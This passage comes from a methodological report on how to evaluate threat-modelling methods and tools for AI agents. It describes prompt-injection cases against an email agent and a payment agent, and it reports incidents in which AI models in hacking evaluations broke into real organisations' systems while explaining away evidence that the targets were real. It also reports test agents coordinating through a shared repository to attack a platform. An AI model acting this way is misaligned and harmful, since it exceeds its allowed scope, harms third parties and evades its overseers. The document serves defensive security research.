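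The evaluator must next decide how finely to divide the threats, which can change the scores even when the methods stay the same. Suppose a list for the email agent has ten threats, one of which is "hostile instructions in text the agent reads". Method A finds that threat and four others, while method B finds five of the others, so both score 50%. If the evaluator splits that entry into message bodies, attachments and stored notes, and method A finds all three, A rises to 7 out of 12 (58%) and B falls to 5 out of 12 (42%).

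Broad entries have the opposite problem, because they hide gaps. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a set of test attacks with 25 OWASP threat categories and counts a category as "represented" if at least one attack belongs to it. Eleven categories qualify, and the attacks partly cover three more. The paper claims only that the test set includes examples from these categories, since one attack can't stand for every variant in its category.

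The evaluator then needs written rules for a match. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, required a full match to include the affected component, the action or failure, its effect on security and any relevant conditions. A partial match included the core failure and its effect but omitted a specific detail. Suppose the reference threat for the email agent is "a stranger's email makes the model save a false note, which the agent later acts on". Then "an attacker could plant false notes in the memory and change the agent's decisions" is a partial match, because it omits the email. "Tampering, memory" does not match.

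A coverage score depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, gave a language model a description of a system and compared the threats it listed with an existing threat model it had not seen. Of the 11 threats on the hidden list, the language model fully matched five and partly matched six. Coverage was therefore 45% if only full matches counted, 73% if partial matches counted as half, and 100% if they counted in full. Some of the matches were partial because the two lists differed in their level of detail. The hidden list had a single entry for an attacker taking over the system's control functions, which the language model had split into several risks.

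Two people should score every item independently, ideally without knowing which method produced it, and record their disagreements before discussing them. They should also map the list to the output to measure coverage, and map the output back to the list to find threats that the list doesn't contain. Somebody then has to decide whether each of these is a mistake or a real threat that the list's makers missed.

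### STRIDE-GPT and the payment protocol

Aviv and colleagues followed much of this procedure in an August 2026 study of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an AI shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. Digitally signed "mandates" record what the user has authorised. The signatures protect a mandate once it is signed, but an attacker can still influence what goes into it beforehand.

In one of their demonstrations, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". An earlier change to the agent's instructions has weakened its check on such claims, so the agent draws up a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The user approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera, with every signature valid.

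The researchers used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. To test how many of these threats a STRIDE analysis would produce, they ran STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool in which a language model writes the threats, once for each type of deployment with GPT-5.3. The input described the protocol's roles, stages and security properties, but left out MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's titles.

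The five runs produced 124 rows, each describing one threat. The judge, a second language model (GPT-5.5), compared each catalogue threat with all 124 rows and gave a verdict, the supporting rows and a reason. Several rows could jointly support one threat, and one row could support several threats. The judge found a full or partial match for 32 of the 48 catalogue threats. The researchers checked those 32 verdicts by hand and changed one, from full to partial.

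| Family of threats | Full | Partial | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent understands | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Faking authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Subverting software and other trusted sources | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or altering transaction state | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Gaps in accountability | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

The study reports coverage of 66.7%. Counting only full matches would give 40%, and giving partial matches half a point would give 53%. If the reference list had consisted of the five families, STRIDE-GPT would have scored 100%.

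The count of 16 misses could be too high. The researchers did not check the judge's "no match" verdicts against STRIDE-GPT's rows, so any match the judge overlooked still counts as a miss. Two outside annotators found that all 16 threats were valid and distinct from those already matched. This is good evidence that the catalogue wasn't padded with duplicates, but it doesn't confirm that STRIDE-GPT missed the 16 threats.

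STRIDE-GPT's score may also be a poor measure of STRIDE itself. Four of the five runs produced exactly 24 rows, or four for each STRIDE category if the tool divided them evenly, so its output format may have limited how much it could find. The tool did worst on the accountability family, with 3 matches out of 7. STRIDE has a whole category for repudiation, and a person working through those cells might well have done better. The researchers ran the tool only once per deployment, so they couldn't measure how much its output varies between runs.

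Coverage also gives all 48 threats equal weight, although Aviv and colleagues rated eight of them as high risk in at least one deployment. STRIDE-GPT could have found all eight or none of them and had the same family totals. Whether it found them would matter more to a payment company than the difference between 60% and 70% coverage.

### Why MAESTRO scores 100%

MAESTRO covers 48 out of 48 threats in this comparison because the reference list is the output of the MAESTRO analysis. Any method, good or bad, would score 100% against its own output. STRIDE-GPT would have scored 100% if the researchers had used its 124 rows as the reference list.

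The mapping in the other direction is more informative because it could have revealed threats missing from the catalogue. All 124 rows matched at least one catalogue threat. This is modest evidence in the catalogue's favour, because a vaguely worded row can usually be matched to one of 48 threats, and the people who wrote the catalogue also judged the matches.

The comparison is also between a research team and an automated tool. The team studied the protocol closely enough to build a working version and attack it, while the tool ran once on each deployment. Aviv and colleagues left out the official MAESTRO tool because it uses the same framework as their catalogue and so wouldn't be an independent baseline. It would still have been a useful control, because if it had also found about 32 of the 48 threats, the gap would probably reflect the researchers' effort more than their choice of method.

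The study shows that one automated STRIDE analysis missed up to 16 valid threats that a skilled team had listed, which is useful to anyone who plans to rely on such a tool. But the study doesn't show that a team using MAESTRO would find more threats than the same team using STRIDE.

### Agreement between scorers

The two annotators agreed on 15 of the 16 misses, or 94%. This sounds impressive, but one of them labelled all 16 threats "distinct" and the other labelled 15 of them that way. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would also agree on 15 out of 16. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

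kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. The annotators may have judged every threat correctly, but because nearly all their answers were the same, their agreement isn't evidence that they could recognise a duplicate or an invalid threat. Including a few known duplicates and invalid threats would have tested that.

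Aviv and colleagues ran a larger agreement study on severity. Their severity score is the average of a conventional rating from 0 to 10 and the sum of ten factors specific to agents, such as autonomy and use of memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply this average by 0.97 because the attacks had been demonstrated but not seen in real use. For the threat of poisoned context before signing, which the camera attack uses, the score is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which falls in the "high" band that starts at 7.0. Lowering one of the ten factors by half a point would give 6.9, or "medium".

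One person assigned the original scores. Eight others then applied the same instructions to 15 threats each, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same band as the original. Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure suited to uneven categories, was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98). The measures differ partly in how they allow for chance, and both give substantial credit for near misses, so the lower one is safer to rely on.

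This is decent evidence that different experts would rate the severity of these threats similarly. It has no bearing on the 66.7%, which depends on whether experts would agree about what counts as a match. To test this agreement, two people would have to score the same sample of threats against STRIDE-GPT's rows, including some that the judge marked as misses.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

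*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 frameworks, ranging from threat catalogues to government guidance, against a much longer list of 193 threats. It scores each framework on each threat: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications came first, with 65.3% coverage.

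OWASP's 65.3% is the share of threats for which it scored 2 or 3 out of 3 (126 of 193), so the lowest mark adds nothing to coverage. The researchers did not calculate the percentage from the mean mark, which was 1.798; a mean of 1.96 would have given 65.3%. Under that calculation, a framework with the lowest mark for every threat would still have scored 33%.

However, counting a 2 as coverage has a large effect. The table shows the top four frameworks. The direct coverage figures for the middle two follow from the published totals.

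| Framework | Marks of 2 or 3 | Marks of 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat list with matching controls | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

ATLAS ranks fourth on the broader count but second on direct coverage. OWASP ranks first on both, but it leads the next two by only six threats on the broader count. A second scorer who defined "indirect coverage" slightly more strictly could erase that lead, and the analysis gives no figure for agreement between scorers.

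The paper's summary also contradicts its results. According to the summary, no framework covers more than half of the threats in any category. But if OWASP covers 65.3% of all the threats, it must cover at least that share of one of the nine categories.

The list limits what the ranking means. A language model generated about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of multi-agent systems, and the researchers organised them into 193. One certified specialist carried out the first review. The model was instructed to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI model, so the ranking is of little use for the email agent, which works alone. Data leakage, unpredictable behaviour and misplaced trust between agents account for 34 threats each, but injection accounts for only 7, so a framework with excellent advice on prompt injection would gain less than four percentage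 points from it.

Every framework got the lowest mark on the same five threats. Two of them concern Monte Carlo tree search, a planning algorithm that many agents don't use. Another is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that no framework could be expected to address directly.

The 16 frameworks also have different purposes. The score measures whether a document contains relevant guidance, so it can't show that an analyst who followed the document would find the threat. A team could use the results to choose reading material for a system with many agents, but the results don't rank threat-modelling methods.

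### Estimating the threats that nobody listed

A coverage score can't include threats missing from the reference list. *Capture-recapture*, the calculation from biology applied earlier to the two car industry teams, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many threats are on neither.

Let the first list have n₁ entries and the second n₂, with m on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n₂, should be roughly the first list's share of all N threats, n₁ / N. Rearranging gives:

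N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all threats are equally easy to find. It also assumes that the population stays the same between the two counts and that nobody makes mistakes when matching entries, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out.

Small samples need a correction. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), two automatic searches flagged 49 and 56 items, with 30 in common. The corrected estimate is 50 × 57 / 31 − 1, or about 91 items in total, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The same correction lowers the estimate for the car industry teams from 26 threats to 25, with an interval from 16 to 34. The teams found 19 between them, so they may have missed almost none of the threats or nearly half.

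In the payment study, the catalogue has 48 threats, STRIDE-GPT matched 32 of them, and all 32 are on both lists. The estimate is 48 × 32 / 32 = 48, which means no threats are missing. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero.

This answer is worthless because, when the second list lies entirely inside the first, n₂ and m are equal and cancel out, leaving only the length of the first list. If STRIDE-GPT had matched only three threats, the answer would still have been 48. The researchers also counted STRIDE-GPT's findings by matching catalogue entry, so a finding could fall outside the catalogue only if they decided that it matched no entry. They decided that for none of the 124 rows.

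The lists weren't independent either, because both analyses started from the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties. Aviv and colleagues also excluded the processing done by card networks and banks, which the protocol doesn't define. An attack there would probably be missing from both lists, and its absence wouldn't change their overlap. Similarly, two analysts who share a diagram are both likely to miss a threat to a component that isn't drawn.

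### When the estimate is useful

Even when the lists are independent, the formula gives a low estimate if some threats are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 threats, half of them obvious and half obscure. Each of two analysts finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, which makes 45 threats each, with 32.5 in common on average. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 threats. Together the analysts have listed about 58, so they would conclude that four or five are missing, when the true number is about 42.

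Using two different methods can cause the opposite error. If a STRIDE analyst lists 20 attacks, an STPA analyst lists 20 unsafe actions, and only two entries match, the formula gives 200. But the overlap may be small only because the methods direct people to different things.

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with known defects. It entered software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used data from NASA professionals who had each searched requirements documents for defects. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the best versions had a median error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson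 and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet.

For a threat model, this suggests asking at least four analysts to list threats to the same system separately, at the same level of detail, and having someone else match their lists. Briand and colleagues recommend a *jackknife* estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of different threats found and adds a fraction of the number that only one person found. If four analysts list a total of 30 different threats, and 12 of those appear on only one list, the estimate is 30 + 12 × 3/4 = 39. The team should treat this as a minimum, because the estimate can't account for threats that none of the four knows enough to recognise.

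A related technique works better when the data come from running the system. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session with an AI system will reveal a new type of failure. The classic Good-Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If the email agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and six types of failure each appear exactly once, the chance of a new type on the next task is about 0.6%.

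A developer who keeps checking this figure and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough tends to stop too early. Li and colleagues provide an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was also tighter than the standard one, which is valid for only a single check.

Their guarantee requires independent sessions that resemble real use, or that differ from it in a known way. A developer can meet this condition for accidents by sampling ordinary mail, and might discover the wrong Maria that way. But an attacker will choose the message most likely to work, so a low estimate from ordinary mail is weak evidence about prompt injection.

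## Testing methods on systems whose weaknesses are already known

A coverage score depends on the quality of its reference list, and the people who write the list often favour one method. One way around this is to test methods on a system whose weaknesses are already known. A *planted flaw* is a weakness that a developer builds into a test system so that researchers can check who finds it. In a *back-test*, researchers apply a method to a real system as it stood before a known incident and check whether the method would have pointed to what went wrong.

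### Seventy planted flaws

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's threat modelling tool in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (May 2026). ThreMoLIA uses a language model (GPT-5 in this study) to write the threats, and supplies it with STRIDE, ATLAS, several OWASP lists and other catalogues. Microsoft's tool applies fixed STRIDE rules to a diagram.

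The test systems were AzureGoat, a cloud service with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63, 10 of them in its AI customer support. Both exist so that people can practise finding security problems. The researchers gave both tools the same diagrams and did not use the list of flaws until the scoring. An expert then counted a flaw as found if at least one threat described it or the condition that lets an attacker exploit it.

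| Test | Flaws | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, diagram only | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| VulnBank, some project documents added | 63 | 54 | Not run |
| VulnBank, more documents added | 63 | 52 | Not run |
| VulnBank, the two runs with documents merged | 63 | 58 | Not run |

ThreMoLIA's best results add up to 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool found every flaw in session management and in code that runs in the user's browser, but missed all ten AI flaws.

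Those ten flaws account for less than half of the gap on VulnBank. Of the other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA found 48 and Microsoft's tool found 35, so ThreMoLIA also did better on conventional weaknesses.

However, ThreMoLIA's 48 comes from runs with extra project documents, which Microsoft's tool did not get. The diagram-only run is a fairer comparison, and there ThreMoLIA led by 46 to 35. That lead of 11 includes any AI flaws the run found, so if it found all ten, ThreMoLIA beat Microsoft's tool by only one conventional flaw. Much of the advantage on conventional flaws may therefore come from the documents and the merging. Reading documents is a real benefit of using a language model, but a human STRIDE analyst can read them too.

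ThreMoLIA's catalogues of AI attacks may also explain its success on the ten AI flaws, so that result doesn't show that its procedure is better than STRIDE with the same catalogues. A useful control would be to give GPT-5 the diagram, the catalogues and a one-line instruction to apply STRIDE. If it also found about 46 flaws, the rest of ThreMoLIA's procedure would be adding little.

Adamov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only two applications, and 63 of the 70 flaws are in one of them. Merging two runs costs more than running Microsoft's tool once. Deciding whether a threat matches a flaw still takes judgement. They developed one of the tools, so hiding from the expert which tool produced each threat matters more than usual, but they don't mention doing this.

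The score also has no penalty for false alarms. The researchers argue that ThreMoLIA automatically removes threats the model has invented, and that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is true, but somebody still has to read every threat on the list. A tool that reported 800 threats could easily score higher than one that reported 80 and be much less useful. A simple remedy is to publish the length of each list next to its coverage, or to score only the 50 threats that each tool ranks highest.

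The VulnBank results also let us check capture-recapture, because the total number of flaws is known. The two runs with documents found 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 between them, so they had 48 in common. The formula gives 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests the runs together missed about half a flaw, but they missed five. Both runs used the same model and much of the same material, so they probably tended to miss the same flaws. A team that runs a language model twice and gets similar lists should not conclude it has found nearly everything.

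### Real flaws are harder to find

Planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones developers make by accident. The best evidence comes from *fuzzing*, which means testing software with a program called a fuzzer that feeds it altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 test programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In 16 of the programs, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs. The test programs also contained 50 real, publicly documented bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

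Results on the planted bugs alone would have made the fuzzers look excellent. The likely explanation is that the planted bugs tended to sit on the path a program takes with ordinary inputs, while the real bugs were further from it.

Threat modelling is a different task, but it could easily have the same problem. People build practice applications to teach students the standard weaknesses, so the flaws are likely to be textbook examples. Those are also the weaknesses that OWASP lists and that appear most often in language models' training data. A method could score 93% on them and still miss an unusual flaw that later causes an incident.

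A tool can also name textbook flaws without examining the system. Cross-site scripting, for example, is a sensible guess for almost any website. In *ThreatCompute*, Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) tested their own language-model tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. The tool identified 29 of 30 known attack techniques in one of them. But it receives security scanner results and a list of possible techniques to choose from. A tool that picked nearly everything on the list would also find nearly all 30, so the 29 means little without the number of wrong picks.

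One solution is to test each method on two versions of a system that differ in a single design decision. In one version of the email agent, the model could save a note after reading any message. In the other, the software would save a note only when the user asked for one. An analyst would earn credit for reporting the false note as an open problem in the first version but not in the second, so guessing would no longer help.

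Bundt and colleagues also recommend planting bugs far from the code that runs most often. The equivalent in threat modelling is a weakness that the analyst can see only by following data through several components, such as one that lets a stranger's email change the agent's behaviour weeks later.

### Setting up a back-test

A back-test avoids the problem of artificial flaws, because the weakness was real and the designers had overlooked it. It needs documents and a version of the method that both predate the incident, analysts who don't know what happened, and similar systems where nothing happened. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 shows how hard each of these is to get.

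According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company regularly gives its models hacking exercises before release. A model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from another machine on the network. The malicious PyPI package described earlier came from one of these exercises, in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the machines connected. Models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident in an environment from the same partner, which brought the total to seven runs.

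The **documents** should be the design documents as they stood before the first incident. In July, the earliest known incidents dated from April 2026, but the fourth turned out to have happened in January, so the documents must predate it. An outsider who reconstructed them from the published reports would know that the internet connection matters and be tempted to draw it, which would give the answer away. The designers believed the environment was sealed, so their own diagram probably showed no internet connection. An analyst using STRIDE who wrote down "no internet access" as a security assumption would have ruled out the incident before examining the first element.

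The organisers also have to use the method as it stood on the same date. For a January 2026 cut-off, that means the seven-layer version of MAESTRO instead of the ten-layer one released in June, OWASP's December 2025 list of 17 threats, and ATLAS without its additions from February and May. Later versions may contain lessons from this incident or similar ones. The organisers should also fix the instructions and the time limit before anyone starts.

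### What counts as finding the incident

The organisers also need a list of what went wrong and a rule for matching threats to it. The list below comes from Anthropic's reports, including *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (end of August 2026).

| What went wrong | Report |
|---|---|
| The machines had an internet connection that neither company knew about | July |
| The prompt did not say which systems were off limits | July |
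| The companies did not check every route to the internet first or watch the runs live | July |
| A fictional target had the same name as a real organisation's website | July |
| Models that could not reach their target looked for others | July |
| Models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real | August |

Suppose an analyst had written "the model breaks out of the test environment". Anthropic points out that the models had nothing to break out of, because the internet connection was already open. A team that acted on this threat might have spent months strengthening the environment's isolation without checking for an open connection. A sensible rule is to give a threat full credit only if the obvious response to it would have prevented the incident. Under this rule, "the model breaks out" would get partial credit at most, while "the environment may be connected to the internet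 by mistake" would get full credit, because the obvious response is to test the connection.

The list can also change as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. A method that prompted analysts to consider whether a model might ignore inconvenient evidence would have received little credit in July but a lot in September. The organisers should therefore date the list and report whether a later version changes the ranking.

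STPA would probably do well on this case because, as with the PyPI package, the action was unsafe because the target was real. But anyone who argues this now already knows what happened, so the argument is a scenario analysis and open to hindsight bias. For a back-test, someone who has never heard of the incident would have to do the analysis.

### Finding analysts who don't know the answer

By late 2026, almost all security specialists have probably heard of these incidents. The organisers could disguise the system, recruit people from other fields, or choose an incident that got less attention. They should also ask each analyst afterwards whether the system seemed familiar, and report the results excluding analysts who recognised it.

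Old threat models are a better source because teams wrote them without knowing what incidents would follow. Many companies keep the ones written during design. An evaluator could collect the threat models of systems that later had incidents, note which method each team used, and score them. The teams would not have been assigned methods at random, so a method might score well only because careful teams chose it. A company that wants better evidence in future can start assigning methods to its projects at random now and store the results.

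Another option is to use a language model for the analysis, provided that its training ended before the incident and it has no internet access. This may be the only way to combine security knowledge with reliable ignorance of a famous incident.

### Systems where nothing happened

If a method produces a warning about accidental internet access for every system, the warning will match this incident but give the team no information about the system. The organisers therefore need to include control systems without this weakness, and they should not tell the analysts which systems are the controls.

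Controls are hard to choose because a system without an incident may have the same weakness. Anthropic examined its internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. An incident can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Someone should test that an environment is sealed before it is used as a control.

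The analysts may quite properly list accidental internet access for a sealed environment and note that a daily check deals with it. Only threats they mark as unresolved should count as warnings. In an invented example with ten open environments and ten sealed ones, the results might be:

| Method | Warnings on open environments | Warnings on sealed environments | Share of warnings that are right |
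|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 53% |
| B | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 88% |

Method A would do better in a back-test without controls, but method B is much more informative about which environments to worry about. A team might still prefer A here, because testing a connection takes minutes and an incident like this one is very damaging. B would be the better choice for a threat that takes weeks to investigate.

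Controls are especially important if the analysts are language models. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models computer logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. The models were good at spotting stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported ordinary activity as an attack. A model that reports too many attacks when reading logs may well report too many threats in threat modelling, although the tasks are different.

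### How much one incident can show

Even a perfect back-test on one incident gives only one result for each method. An attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 shows how much the choice of incident matters. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of test agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They all installed software from a shared package repository, which did not keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents used it to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

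An accurate data flow diagram of OpenAI's system would have included the repository, with a flow from every agent. An analyst who applied STRIDE's information disclosure prompt to the repository would have had a fair chance of asking whether one agent could see what another had put there. In the other case, the internet connection was missing from the design. STRIDE might therefore pass one back-test and fail the other, and a critic or a defender could cite whichever result suited them.

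A larger set of incidents would solve this. If one method elicits 80% of incidents and another elicits 60%, a study needs about 80 incidents per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2²). Testing both methods on the same incidents may reduce that number. But companies rarely publish enough about an incident to reconstruct the system's design, and the incidents they do publish are unlikely to be typical. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the affected organisations that the company could reach had not noticed anything, so those incidents might never have become public without Anthropic's review.

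### Language models as analysts

Language models could make larger tests practical, because a model can analyse the same system a hundred times in an afternoon, while a trial with people may need hundreds of teams.

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems designed for Amazon's cloud service, each with a threat model written by security engineers. The engineers' work took more than 2,500 hours. Running six language models on the finished set cost about $500. Each language model received the code that defines a system, with or without a description of how its parts connect, and with or without three worked examples. Three runs of every combination produced 7,200 threat models, at about seven cents each.

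The scores again depend heavily on the reference list. With the extra description and the examples, GPT-4.1 covered 98.7% of the expected threats under STRIDE, 90.0% under OWASP's Top 10 and 49.9% under MITRE's ATT&CK. STRIDE has only six categories, so a model can score well by naming all six for every system, whereas ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques. The 98.7% is therefore weak evidence that the model found nearly all the threats.

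The effect of the worked examples is more interesting for comparing methods. The table shows STRIDE coverage for four of the models, all with the extra description.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 92.9% |

The same change in instructions greatly raised GPT-4o's scores and sharply lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's. These models are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a threat-modelling method is also a set of instructions, and the method that works best with GPT-4o might not be the best with Haiku. Researchers should repeat any comparison of methods on several models.

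Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, came to a similar conclusion. They collected 56 threat models from six tools and compared them with four baselines written by human novices and experts, for two systems that use biometric login. The instructions and the underlying model accounted for about equal shares of the differences between tools, so a new tool may beat an old one only because it uses a better model.

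The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and did worst on the threats that experts had found. Newer models may do better. The researchers matched threats automatically with software that compares the meaning of sentences. This makes the study easy to repeat, but the software may reject a correct threat in unusual wording or accept a vague one that uses the right terms. Checking a sample of matches and non-matches by hand would show how often these errors occur.

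*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, presented in September 2025, has the largest reference list, with 745 known threats for 24 systems, or about 31 per system. The study used o1, o3 and Sonnet to compare a single model working through STRIDE with two models working together. The models found plausible threats that were not on the list, but their threat models lacked the depth and reliability of the experts'. A test using a list this long could detect fairly small differences between methods on these 24 systems, but the list is a much smaller sample of systems than of threats.

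How a list was made also affects how well a tool scores on it. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark of 50 banking systems in which Microsoft's tool generated the threats and experts then approved them. Microsoft's tool was almost certain to do best on that list, but it found little more than half of the flaws on VulnBank's list.

### Memorised answers

The answers may have been in a language model's training data, since AzureGoat, VulnBank and the ACSE-Eval data set are all public. In the ThreMoLIA study, this could have helped only the language model, because Microsoft's rules aren't learned from training data. Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications before showing them to GPT-5. This was a sensible but weak precaution, since a model could recognise an application by its structure.

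As a better check, the researchers could give the model the renamed diagram and ask which application it shows. They could also move a flaw, for example by adding a permission check in one place and removing it in another, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. If the model still reports the original flaw, its answer probably comes from its training data. The safest option is a new, unpublished system, although each one can be used only until its answers leak.

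Memorisation distorts the comparison less when the same model uses both methods. If GPT-5 has memorised 30 of VulnBank's flaws, it may report them whether it follows STRIDE or MAESTRO, which raises both scores and shrinks the difference between them. A test on a familiar system could therefore make two methods look equivalent when one is better on new systems.

### Variation between runs

The same model can give different answers to the same question. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested several models on known weaknesses in real web software, and repeated each test three times. No model gave the same results every time, though Gemini came close. For some others, a repeat was comparable to a coin flip. Claude's detection rate was 15% higher than Gemini's, but its results were much less consistent.

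A single run is therefore a poor basis for judging a method, which is a further reason for caution about the STRIDE-GPT result on the payment protocol. Merging several runs has the opposite problem. If a model has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.5^k after *k* runs:

| Merged runs | Chance of finding the flaw |
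|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 6 | 98% |

Merging six runs of a method would make it look almost twice as good as running it once. ThreMoLIA's best result on VulnBank merged two configurations, each of which the researchers had run three times. They based their analysis on "aggregated results", and if that means a flaw counted when any run found it, up to six runs contributed to the 58. Microsoft's tool gives the same output every time, so more runs would not have improved its result. ThreMoLIA's extra runs are a fair advantage if they cost little, but merging them also accumulates false alarms, which the score did not include.

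A fair comparison runs both methods the same number of times and reports the average for a single run, the spread between runs and the merged result. Extra runs make these figures more precise, but only for that model on that system. A thousand runs of GPT-5 are more like one analyst repeating the work a thousand times than like a thousand analysts, so they can't show how another model or a person would do.

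### Whether the results carry over to people

The main obstacle to using language models in place of people is that current models already know about AI attacks. A beginner can fill in every STRIDE cell for the email agent without thinking of prompt injection, but a current model will probably mention it after seeing the words "language model" and "incoming email". Plain STRIDE would then appear to elicit prompt injection, when the knowledge came from the model.

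Such a model, like a human specialist, would gain little from a list of AI threats. A test on models is therefore likely to underestimate how much MAESTRO's lists or ASTRIDE's four named threats would help a team new to AI. The test may be more informative about procedures, such as MAESTRO's search across layers or STPA's questions about unsafe actions, because these make a difference even to an analyst who knows the attacks.

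Models and people also fail in different ways. A long, repetitive method could do better with models than with people, who get bored by the fiftieth cell. An instruction that a person would interpret with common sense may confuse a model, as the worked examples apparently did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best check would be to have several models and a modest number of human teams apply the same two methods to the same systems. If the same method did better with both groups on most systems, researchers could use models for the larger tests with more confidence.

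Many teams will use a person and a model together, and results from testing either one alone can't predict how that will go. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, all 21 students with AI advice took the model's first answer, but only 2 of them had any practical experience of security. People with more experience might have questioned the advice, so the results a model gets with a method could carry over well to a team of beginners who accept whatever it writes, and less well to experts who edit it.

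Crossman and colleagues tested this kind of use more directly at the bank JP Morgan Chase. Their tool, Auspex, writes a threat model in minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand, and security experts rated its output on real banking systems for quality and usefulness. Such ratings can show whether a list of threats is worth a professional's time, which the ThreMoLIA study did not measure. But experts can't mark a tool down for missing a threat they haven't thought of either. Catching those omissions still requires a test on flaws that somebody else already knows about.

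## A worked comparison using only scenario analyses

Planted flaws and back-tests need test systems, old documents and analysts who don't know the answers. A team that has only the email agent and no budget for a trial can still compare methods on paper, provided it sets the rules first and claims no more than the result supports. Suppose its candidates are STRIDE, STRIDE plus a catalogue of AI threats, and MAESTRO.

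### The protocol

1. Write down the claim. Huang says that STRIDE "needs significant augmentation" to be effective for AI agents, which is too vague to score. A testable version is "on this diagram, MAESTRO's written steps elicit more of the chosen scenarios than STRIDE's do with the same list of AI threats".
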